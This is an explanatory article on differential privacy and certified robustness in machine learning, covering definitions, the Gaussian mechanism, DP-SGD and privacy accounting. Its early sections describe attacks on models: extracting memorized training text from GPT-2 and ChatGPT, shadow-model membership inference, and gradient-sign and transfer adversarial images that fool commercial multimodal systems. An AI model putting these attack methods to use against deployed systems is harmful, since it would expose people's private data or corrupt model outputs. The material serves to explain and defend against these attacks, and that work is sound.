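# What Differential Privacy and Certified Robustness Guarantee in Machine Learning, and What They Cost

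## What problems do these two guarantees address?

Differential privacy limits how much any single record in the training data can influence the trained model. Certified robustness is a proof that a model's prediction stays the same when someone alters its input by less than a stated amount. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) traces differential privacy to a 2006 definition that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith developed with statistical databases in mind. Work on certified robustness came after researchers found in 2013 that barely visible changes to a photograph can make an accurate image recognition system misclassify it.

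### How a model learns from data

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, an image classifier outputs a probability for each class ("cat", "dog", "aeroplane") and predicts the class with the highest probability. A language model similarly outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces text by picking a token, appending it to the text so far, and repeating the process.

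Most such models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer first chooses a loss, which scores how wrong the model is on one example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. For a photo of a cat, this loss is about 0.1 if a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1. For a language model, the right answer is the next token in the training text.

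The training program then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that records how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry lowers the loss. In practice the program averages the gradients over a small random batch of examples, takes one step, draws another batch and carries on for many thousands of steps:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient over the batch

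In stochastic gradient descent, every example in a batch contributes its own gradient to the parameter update, so it leaves some trace in the finished model.

Developers care more about how a model performs on new inputs than on its training examples, so they hold back a test set and report test accuracy, the share of test examples the model gets right. A model that does much better on its training data than on the test set has overfitted. Test accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, and it does not measure two kinds of failure. An accurate model can still reveal what its training data contained, and it can misclassify an input that a person could not distinguish from one it classifies correctly.

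### Models that reveal their training data

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on web pages, continues the prompt "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg..." with text containing a real person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address (Google, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, 2020). The example comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used only the model's outputs. They generated a large number of texts with GPT-2 and selected those to which it assigned a much higher probability than a comparison measure would suggest. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were word-for-word copies from the training data.

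The person's details were already on the web as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still see a privacy problem because the model repeats the details outside the context in which the person shared them. A model trained on private messages would be vulnerable to the same attack, which could expose text that was never public.

A large language model can store a few training passages exactly even when it hardly overfits, because overfitting is measured as a gap between average losses. GPT-2's training loss, for example, was only about 10% below its test loss. Many people had assumed that with so little overfitting, large language models could not leak individual examples.

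Memorization is a model's reproduction of stretches of its training data, but not every reproduction is a concern. GPT-2 completes a San Francisco street address with a correct zip code, which hardly counts as a leak. Carlini and colleagues therefore counted how many training documents contain a string, and considered its reproduction more troubling when fewer do. A capable model can also produce a training passage simply because the passage is predictable, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, require researchers to run the same test on comparable text that the model never trained on. Earlier researchers had searched for a short prompt that makes a model output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and took finding one as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used the same method to make Llama 2, released in 2023,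 output a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, which could not have been in its training data. On Wikipedia text, another model reproduced ten-token endings from unseen articles about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization there was ordinary prediction.

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters in practice. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the threat is overstated because developers train on huge, mostly public collections, pass over them only a few times, and exact extraction usually requires text that the collection repeats. Carlini and colleagues extracted strings found in only one document, but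 one web page can contain the same string many times, so their result conflicts with the point about repetition less than it seems to. The objection concerns pre-training, the broad first stage on general text, and is weaker for a hospital that trains a model on a few thousand patient files.

An attacker can learn something sensitive without extracting any text. Membership inference means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model trained on the records of people with a certain disease, where anyone who establishes that a patient's record was used learns the diagnosis. Their attack works because models tend to give different, often more confident, outputs on records they were trained on. They trained imitations of the target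 model on their own data, so they knew which records each imitation had been trained on. They then trained a classifier to tell those records from others by the imitations' output probabilities. The attack was right more than 70% of the time against a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records. Its median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's cloud service trained on 10,000 shopping records.

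*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) describes membership inference as a game. A developer trains a model on a dataset either with or without one person's record. The attacker examines the finished model and guesses whether the record was included. Random guessing is right half the time, so any success rate above 50% measures leakage.

The game deliberately leaves out general facts. Suppose a model shows that a visible trait is correlated with a genetic disease. Anyone can then draw conclusions about people with that trait, including people whose records the developer never held. Shokri and colleagues point out that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent this. In the game, privacy covers only what a model reveals about people because it was trained on their records.

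### Models that tiny changes can fool

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a network had recognized correctly and made changes too small for people to see, after which the network labelled all of them "ostrich".

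The best-known case is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that an image classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and moved each pixel value by 0.007, on a scale where that is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The classifier's answer became "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence, according to the figure's caption in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*. Finding the change took a single gradient computation. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and steps downhill. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and steps uphill:

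change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

Here ε is the size of the step, 0.007 for the panda, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel value. (The same letter has an unrelated meaning in differential privacy.)

Any claim about "small" changes needs a way to measure them, and researchers mostly use two. If an image has three grey pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and these become 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80, the change is (0.03, −0.04, 0).

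- The ℓ2 norm is the total length of the change: the square root of 0.03² + 0.04² + 0², which is 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value: 0.04.

With three pixels, the two norms are close. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 values, they can differ widely. Shifting every value by 0.007 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.007 and an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The single-value change is therefore smaller in ℓ2 but much larger in ℓ∞, so a guarantee stated in one norm does not carry over at the same size to the other.

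The large number of values also helps to explain why the attack works. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 values and a shift of 0.007, the sum rises by over a thousand times m. Random noise has much less effect because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of change on images of handwritten digits. Crafted changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times as large left it at 51%, even though people could hardly read the noisy digits.

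Current systems have the same weakness. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs so that commercial models that accept both images and text would describe a different scene. When no pixel value could change by more than 16/255 (about 0.06), the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten such models. With a limit of 8/255, it still succeeded 47.7% of the time across six of them. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and on GPT-5.5 a high reasoning setting raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

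### Defences that have held so far, and proofs

A model's safety depends on what an attacker can see and change, which a threat model specifies. In the threat model of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, the attacker sees only the target's text responses, not its parameters or gradients, and may change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount. Even so, their attack reached success rates of up to 97% on commercial models, and up to 93% when they sent the target no queries before the final test. They computed the altered images on freely available models and relied on the same changes working on the target.

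The obvious response is to train on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method known as adversarial training. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is an empirical defence, which means it has been tested only against attacks that people have tried so far, and an attacker needs to find only one that the defender overlooked. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* how attackers moved to several smaller steps, researchers proposed a new defence called defensive distillation, and attackers then broke that as well.

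A defence can also look stronger than it is. In a thought experiment from OpenAI, a model stops giving out probabilities and returns only its top label. Tiny changes to an image then usually leave the output unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But every image that fooled the model before still fools it, and an attacker who finds those images another way, for instance by working on a similar model, can still use them against this one.

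Privacy has a similar history. Data holders long relied on anonymization, which removes names and other identifiers, but others then matched the "anonymous" records to people using outside information. According to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, researchers wanted a formal definition of privacy because such rules of thumb kept failing. In both fields, failed attacks are weak evidence of protection, because the next attacker may be cleverer or know more.

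A proof covers every attack within its threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For example, a certificate for an image might establish that no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 can alter the predicted label. The certificate does not cover changes outside the threat model, such as a slight rotation of the picture, which can change the pixel values by an ℓ2 norm far above 0.5.

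### The form that both guarantees share

Both guarantees limit how much an output can change when something it depends on changes by a bounded amount. Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can change when one record is added to or removed from the dataset. Training involves chance, so the limit applies to probabilities. Adding or removing the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This caps an attacker's success in the two-worlds game, whatever method or outside knowledge the attacker uses. Certified robustness guarantees that the predicted label stays the same when a single input changes by less than a stated distance. A certificate usually applies to one prediction on one input, whereas differential privacy is a property of the training procedure.

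Both guarantees usually rely on random noise. Without randomness, training on a given dataset always produces the same model, so an attacker who knows the rest of the data can in principle detect any difference that one person's record makes. Adding noise during training makes that difference harder to detect. For robustness, randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which a small change to the original input can shift only a little. Other methods prove robustness without noise by tracking every value that an altered input could produce through the network, but they restrict the network's design and require much more computation as it grows.

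Noise also hides some of the information the model needs. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020 that differentially private training takes longer and usually lowers accuracy, because the model fails to learn rare cases. The leading language models of the time were trained without it. In randomized smoothing, the classifier has to recognize objects through the noise and run many times for each prediction.

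## What does differential privacy promise, and what does a given ε mean?

Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, added noise to protect people decades before anyone defined differential privacy. A person who faces an embarrassing yes-or-no question first flips a coin in private. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) shows that someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes. The researcher can still estimate p, the share of people whose true answer is yes, because the expected share of "yes" responses is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% of people say "yes", the estimate of p is 30%.

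A person's true answer changes the probability of either reply by a factor of at most 3. In differential privacy, this factor is e^ε, so randomized response has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

### The definition

A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the procedure, such as a complete training run, and its output is whatever the developer releases.
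- D and D′ are neighbours, which means that they differ in one unit of data.
- S is any set of outputs, for instance all models that complete a certain prompt with a certain person's phone number.
- Pr is a probability over the random choices inside M. The datasets themselves are fixed.
- ε sets the factor e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8.
- δ is a small extra allowance. With δ = 0 the guarantee is "pure" differential privacy.

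The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions. If it fails on even one contrived dataset in which a single record stands out, the guarantee fails. So ε describes the worst case, and most people in an ordinary dataset may have more protection than ε guarantees.

Even a small δ can allow serious privacy failures. For example, suppose a procedure publishes each record in full with probability 1 in 100,000 and does nothing else. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but on a million records it exposes about ten people. Draft guidelines from the US standards agency NIST (2023) warn of such "catastrophic" failures. Developers usually guard against them by setting δ well below 1 divided by the number of records.

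### What counts as one unit of data

Researchers use several definitions of "neighbouring" datasets. Under add/remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under replacement, both have the same number of records and one record differs. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a procedure with ε = 2 under add/remove may have an ε as high as 4 under replacement. A third definition, zeroing-out, swaps one record for a blank that contributes nothing, so the dataset stays the same size.

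The choice between removing, blanking and replacing a record affects how much noise a procedure needs. Suppose each record contributes a gradient of length at most C to a sum. Removing or blanking a record shifts the sum by at most C. Replacing it can shift the sum by as much as 2C, if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions, and hiding that shift takes twice the noise.

The privacy unit often matters more than ε. NIST imagines a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether the customer bought 610 lattes or 611. An attacker may still learn whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those possibilities differ by far more than one sale. Making everything from one customer the unit extends the guarantee to all of that customer's purchases. The usual method is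 to cap each person's contribution at k events and multiply the noise by k.

For language models, the best unit of privacy is hard to define because one person's details can appear in many web documents. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers a single document a more feasible unit. The guarantee then limits the risk for each document, and is much weaker for a person who appears in fifty of them.

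### What ε allows an attacker to do

In the membership inference game, let S be the set of models for which the attacker guesses that the record was included. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], with the record in D, is the true-positive rate, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], with the record left out, is the false-positive rate. The definition becomes a limit on the attack:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly says that 1% of the records outside the training data were in it can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of the records that were. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.7%.

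The same number also limits how far the attacker's belief can move. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the model equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities of that model. With δ = 0 this ratio is at most e^ε:

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

An attacker who starts out 50% certain can become at most 73% certain at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. If the attacker starts at 1%, the limit drops to about 7% at ε = 2, but only to 97% at ε = 8.

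### Post-processing, side information and groups

Processing a released model, for example by querying it or fine-tuning it on other data, cannot weaken the guarantee. Let g be the function applied to the model. The result is in a set S exactly when the model is in T, the set of models that g maps into S. The definition limits how much one record can change the probability of T, so the same limit applies to S, with the same ε and δ. Dwork and Roth extend this to real-world consequences. Suppose an insurer who reads a differentially private study would raise a person's premium with probability 1% if the study excluded that person's record. If the study included the record, the probability would be at most about 1.1% at ε = 0.1.

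The inequality also holds whatever the attacker knows, even if the attacker has every record except one. One of the matching attacks that defeated anonymization used public film ratings to identify Netflix subscribers. If the release had been differentially private, those ratings would have helped an attacker learn only slightly more about a subscriber in the dataset than about one outside it.

The guarantee limits what an attacker can learn from the use of one person's record, not everything the attacker can learn from a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) compares what an attacker infers from a release with what the same attacker would infer if the data holder had first replaced the person's record with a fixed one. As in the membership inference game, learning general facts about a population does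 not count as a breach, though whether inferences from those facts can still harm privacy is disputed. The guarantee also does not cover other releases. If a hospital publishes exact statistics and later publishes noisy ones from the same records, the noise does not protect the first publication.

The guarantee weakens as the number of differing records grows. To compare a dataset that holds k copies of a record with one that holds none, remove the copies one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, plus δ, so the guarantee for all k copies has kε in place of ε. The δ terms are multiplied by the factors from other steps and add up to at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, five copies have ε = 5 and a δ of about 0.003. For ten copies, δ is about 0.8, which leaves almost no guarantee. Privacy losses also add up when the same data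 is used repeatedly.

### Gaussian noise on one average

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average age of 1,000 patients, and treats two datasets as neighbours if replacing one patient's record turns one into the other. It first limits each age to the range 0 to 100, because otherwise one extreme entry could move the average by any amount. Replacing one patient can then change the average by at most 100/1,000 = 0.1 years, and this maximum is called the sensitivity.

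The Gaussian mechanism adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. An attacker who knows the other 999 ages must then distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most 0.1 years apart. The difficulty depends only on the ratio μ = sensitivity/σ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversion table in which ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 0.5. The hospital therefore needs σ = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 years, and the published average will be within 0.4 years of the true average about 95% of the time.

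The answer is less accurate when the group is smaller or ε is lower. With 100 patients, the sensitivity rises to 1 year and the 95% error rises to about 4 years. With 1,000 patients and ε = 1, σ is 0.37 years.

Gaussian noise never achieves δ = 0, because far out in the tails the ratio between the heights of the two bell curves exceeds any fixed e^ε. Here δ allows for rare outputs that reveal more than ε permits, but none comes close to publishing a whole record. Laplace noise does achieve δ = 0, and for a single average at ε = 2 its standard deviation would be only 0.07 years. Gaussian noise becomes attractive when the output has many entries, as a gradient does. If one record can shift each of d entries by c, Laplace noise must scale with the sum of the shifts, d × c, while Gaussian noise must scale with their ℓ2 norm, √d × c.

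The textbook formula for the Gaussian mechanism sets the noise's standard deviation σ to √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × sensitivity/ε, and its proof covers only ε below 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) criticizes published work for long misusing the formula. At ε = 2, the formula still meets the guarantee but adds more noise than necessary. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives a σ of about 0.48 times the sensitivity when the guarantee requires 0.50, so the true ε is larger than the stated one.

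### The full trade-off curve

The hospital's average satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs at once. It has ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and also ε = 1 with a δ of about 0.007. A version of the definition called f-differential privacy, or f-DP, captures all these pairs in a single trade-off curve. For each false-positive rate α, f(α) is a lower bound on the false-negative rate, the share of present records that the attacker misses. Random guessing gives the straight line 1 − α. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) measures leakage by the largest distance between the curve and this line.

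Someone who knows only one (ε, δ) pair can draw only a crude curve:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α, e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − α)}

The middle term is the earlier limit on true positives, and the last term is the same limit with the two datasets swapped. For Gaussian noise the exact curve is f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The table shows how much the two curves can differ when δ = 10⁻⁵, using Gomez and colleagues' conversion from ε to μ.

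| ε | μ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives, from the pair alone | The same, for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 26% |

Gomez and colleagues examined the training settings of an image classifier with a reported ε of 8. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the full privacy curve limits an attack's true-positive rate to 61%, whereas a single (ε, δ) pair limits it only to 99.95%. They want developers to report μ, which also makes guarantees comparable. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, despite the larger ε. Reporting μ works well for noisy-gradient training but not for every procedure, and a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero is not enough to derive any μ.

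### From membership to other attacks

Data-protection guidelines are often concerned with risks other than membership inference. An attacker may try to single out one person's record (re-identification), infer a missing fact such as a diagnosis (attribute inference), or rebuild the record (reconstruction). Researchers used to calculate these risks with separate formulas that gave inconsistent and overly pessimistic answers. Kulynych and colleagues prove one bound for all of them:

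chance of success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the release. The attacker in the proof knows how the procedure works, holds every record except the target's, and has some prior idea of what that record contains. The last column of the table can therefore also be read as a limit on this attacker's success. If the attacker could guess the record correctly 1% of the time without the release, a release with Gaussian noise at ε = 8 raises this to at most 26%.

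Kulynych and colleagues applied the bound to the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Their bound limits the rise in an attacker's success rate to 52 percentage points, compared with more than 99 under a standard analysis. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences, limiting the rise in reconstruction risk to 15 points. Their bound let them meet this limit with less noise than an earlier method required, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

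A low figure can mislead if the baseline is badly chosen, as Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the attacker's gain from the census release below 0.001 percentage points. But someone who always guesses "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so average accuracy can barely rise, and a small gain doesn't show that people with the disease are protected.

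### The dispute over choosing ε

A common complaint is that nobody has a principled way to choose ε. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) argues that comparing a world with a person's data to one without it doesn't give particular values a concrete meaning, and that guidance has mostly consisted of lists of values from past releases. In practice, the norms conflict. In its draft guidelines, NIST treats ε ≤ 1 as conservative, notes that many deployments use values up to 20, and lists the choice as an open question. A common rule of thumb in deep learning is to keep ε below 10. When NIST published its final guidelines in March 2025, co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

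Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, replies that setting ε is hard because privacy risk depends on who receives the information and what they already know, so any rigorous measure would have the same problem. People cannot say in general what accuracy a classifier needs either, but they still measure it. Cyffers worries that complaints about ε push organizations towards methods that seem easier to explain but protect less, such as k-anonymity, which makes each record share its identifying features with at least k − 1 others. Applying k-anonymity twice to the same data can be enough to expose individuals.

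Cyffers also argues that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks. Suppose randomized response covers 3,790 emojis instead of two answers. At ε = ln 3, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. To report the true one 75% of the time, as in the coin-flip survey, ε has to be about 9.3. This is a good argument if the attacker starts with no idea which emoji a person chose, but it fails if the attacker has already narrowed the choice to two. If the reported emoji is one of those two, it is more than 11,000 times as likely as the other to be the true answer. The protection a large ε gives therefore depends on what the attacker already knows, which the definition was meant to make irrelevant.

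Cyffers argues more convincingly that people should look harder at what ε covers. Apple advertised a budget of 1 for its first deployment but allowed 16 per day, so the total soon became too large to be meaningful. Developers can also lower ε by protecting only the labels in a dataset and treating the other features as public, even when those features predict the label well. Cyffers holds that only the order of magnitude of ε matters, and would therefore keep (ε, δ) as the common format for reporting and leave finer measures to internal calculations. Gomez and colleagues' example counts against that advice, because a reader who sees only the pair cannot tell a limit of 61% from one of 99.95%.

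*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) derives ε from a decision about risk. The data holder states how much a release may raise an attacker's odds of learning a sensitive fact about someone in the data, relative to the odds for someone outside it. This limit can vary with what the attacker believed beforehand. In the paper's example, the limit is a doubling if taking part in the study didn't affect the attacker's prior odds, and a tenfold increase if the attacker thought participants were far less likely to have the sensitive trait. The data holder converts each limit into an ε and uses the smallest. Changing one person's answer counts as a removal and an addition, so it can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^(2ε), and an ε of about 0.35 keeps the increase to at most a doubling. The data holder still has to decide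 whether a doubling is acceptable, but a hospital board or a patients' group can debate that without knowing what ε is.

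## How is a network trained with noisy gradients, and how is its privacy budget counted?

The hospital in the last section protected an average by limiting each patient's contribution and adding Gaussian noise. Each step of training a neural network also averages gradients, so a developer can protect each of these averages in the same way.

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) added noise to the gradients during training rather than to the finished parameters. Nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move a network's parameters over a whole training run, and adding enough noise at the end to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Others had already added noise to gradient descent, but this version, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), became the standard one. Its main advance was a much tighter way of counting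 the privacy loss.

### One training step

A step of DP-SGD has five parts:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its ℓ2 norm exceeds a chosen limit C, the clipping norm, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
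5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters a small step against the result.

From here on, σ is the noise multiplier, the standard deviation of the noise divided by C. (In the hospital example it was the standard deviation itself.)

Take a model with two parameters, a batch of three examples, C = 1 and σ = 1:

| Example | Gradient | Norm | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
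| B | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| C | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (−0.3, 1.2). Suppose the random noise is (0.5, −0.7). The noisy sum is then (0.2, 0.5), and dividing by 3 gives about (0.07, 0.17). With a step size of 0.1, the first parameter falls by 0.007 and the second by 0.017.

The noise overwhelms the signal here because the batch is tiny. With 3,000 examples in the same proportions, the clipped sum would be (−300, 1,200), but the noise would still be about 1 per entry because it only has to hide one example, regardless of batch size. Private training therefore works better with large batches.

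The program divides by the expected batch size because the actual size can depend on whether a particular person's record is in the dataset. Step 2 needs individual gradients, but ordinary training software directly computes only the batch average, so Abadi and colleagues had to write a new operation. To save memory, they computed gradients in small groups and added the noise once several groups were complete.

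### Why the gradients need clipping

Clipping limits how far one example can move the sum, just as the hospital's limit on ages did. Without it, one unusual example could move the sum by any distance, and no amount of noise would be enough to hide its effect. In the table, removing example C shifts the clipped sum by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the largest shift that clipping allows.

Many developers clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually do so after averaging, which doesn't help with privacy. If example C had a gradient of (3,000, 4,000), it would almost entirely determine the direction of the average, and shortening the average afterwards wouldn't change that direction.

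Clipping also biases the average gradient. The average of the three original gradients is (0.7, 1.47), whereas the average of the clipped ones is (−0.1, 0.4). The first entry has changed sign, so even without noise the program would move the first parameter the wrong way. A larger batch makes the noise relatively smaller but doesn't remove this bias. Examples with the longest gradients lose the most influence, and these are often the ones the model gets badly wrong.

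A larger C reduces the bias but increases the noise, whose standard deviation is σC. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients during training. The choice affects accuracy but not the formal guarantee, because doubling C doubles both the largest possible contribution and the noise. Their ratio μ therefore stays at 1/σ for a step that uses the whole dataset. With σ = 1, one such step already has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and training takes thousands of steps.

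### Adding up the privacy loss

Releases that are harmless separately can be damaging together. Dwork and Roth give the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait. Privacy loss also accumulates when the answers are noisy, because an attacker can combine many of them and average out some of the noise.

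Composition theorems are the rules for adding up privacy loss, and a privacy accountant is the program that applies them. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) points out that a privately trained model's guarantee is computed rather than measured. Two accountants can correctly give very different values of ε for the same training run, because each value is an upper limit on the privacy loss.

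The accountant normally computes ε for an attacker who sees the noisy sum from every step. This attacker may also know the model's parameters and control all the other training data. The finished model is a function of the noisy sums, so the post-processing rule extends the guarantee to it. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Annamalai showing that, for losses like those of neural networks, releasing only the final model and hiding the earlier steps does not in general lower ε. Any such reduction would need further assumptions about the loss.

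The accounting matters even for a fixed procedure, such as 1,000 steps on the full dataset with a noise multiplier of 50. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise gives each of these steps an ε of about 0.097 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

**Basic composition** dates from the first years of differential privacy. If one step can change the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, then T steps can change it by at most a factor of e^(Tε). More generally, T steps that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (Tε, Tδ)-differentially private. For the 1,000 steps, this gives ε ≈ 97 at δ = 0.01, and a factor of e⁹⁷ is too large to offer meaningful protection.

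The rule requires fresh noise at every step. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, describe a pair of releases in which the first is a true answer plus noise and the second is that same noise. Each release is private on its own, but subtracting the second from the first recovers the true answer exactly.

Basic composition is so pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker gets lucky at every step. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more likely that output is with the person's record than without it:

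privacy loss = ln(Pr[output with the record] / Pr[output without the record])

A positive loss is evidence that the record is present, and a negative loss wrongly suggests that it is absent. For a full-batch Gaussian step in the worst case, the loss follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. At σ = 50 the mean is 0.0002 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so nearly half the steps mislead the attacker. Basic composition still counts a loss of 0.097 for every step, almost five standard deviations above the mean.

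Over 1,000 steps, the means add up to 0.2. The fluctuations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 0.63. A total loss near 97 is therefore practically impossible.

**Advanced composition**, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, takes this cancellation into account. For T steps and any extra allowance δ′, the total is

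ε_total = ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1), with δ_total = Tδ + δ′

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the first term is 14.7 and the second is 9.9, so ε is about 25 at a δ of about 0.01. Because the theorem holds for any private procedure, it uses only the pair (ε, δ) for each step, not the bell-curve shape of the privacy loss. It still adds up 1,000 separate δ terms.

**The moments accountant** of Abadi and colleagues keeps more information about each step. For a range of positive numbers λ, it computes

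α(λ) = ln(average of e^(λ × privacy loss))

This quantity gives heavy weight to large losses. It also simply adds up over steps, and the accountant converts the total to a δ only once, at the end:

δ = the smallest value of e^(α(λ) − λε) over all λ

For the 1,000 Gaussian steps, the total is α(λ) = ρλ(λ + 1), where ρ = T/(2σ²) = 0.2. Minimizing over λ gives δ = e^(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)), and solving for ε gives

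ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is now about 3.2. The same formula appears in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a definition by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke that summarizes a procedure with a single number, ρ. Ilya Mironov's Rényi differential privacy records a separate bound for each λ, and it became the usual way to do this kind of accounting. These ideas emerged at almost the same time. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) lists work by Bun and Steinke, by Dwork and Rothblum, and by Mironov as the basis of the moments accountant.

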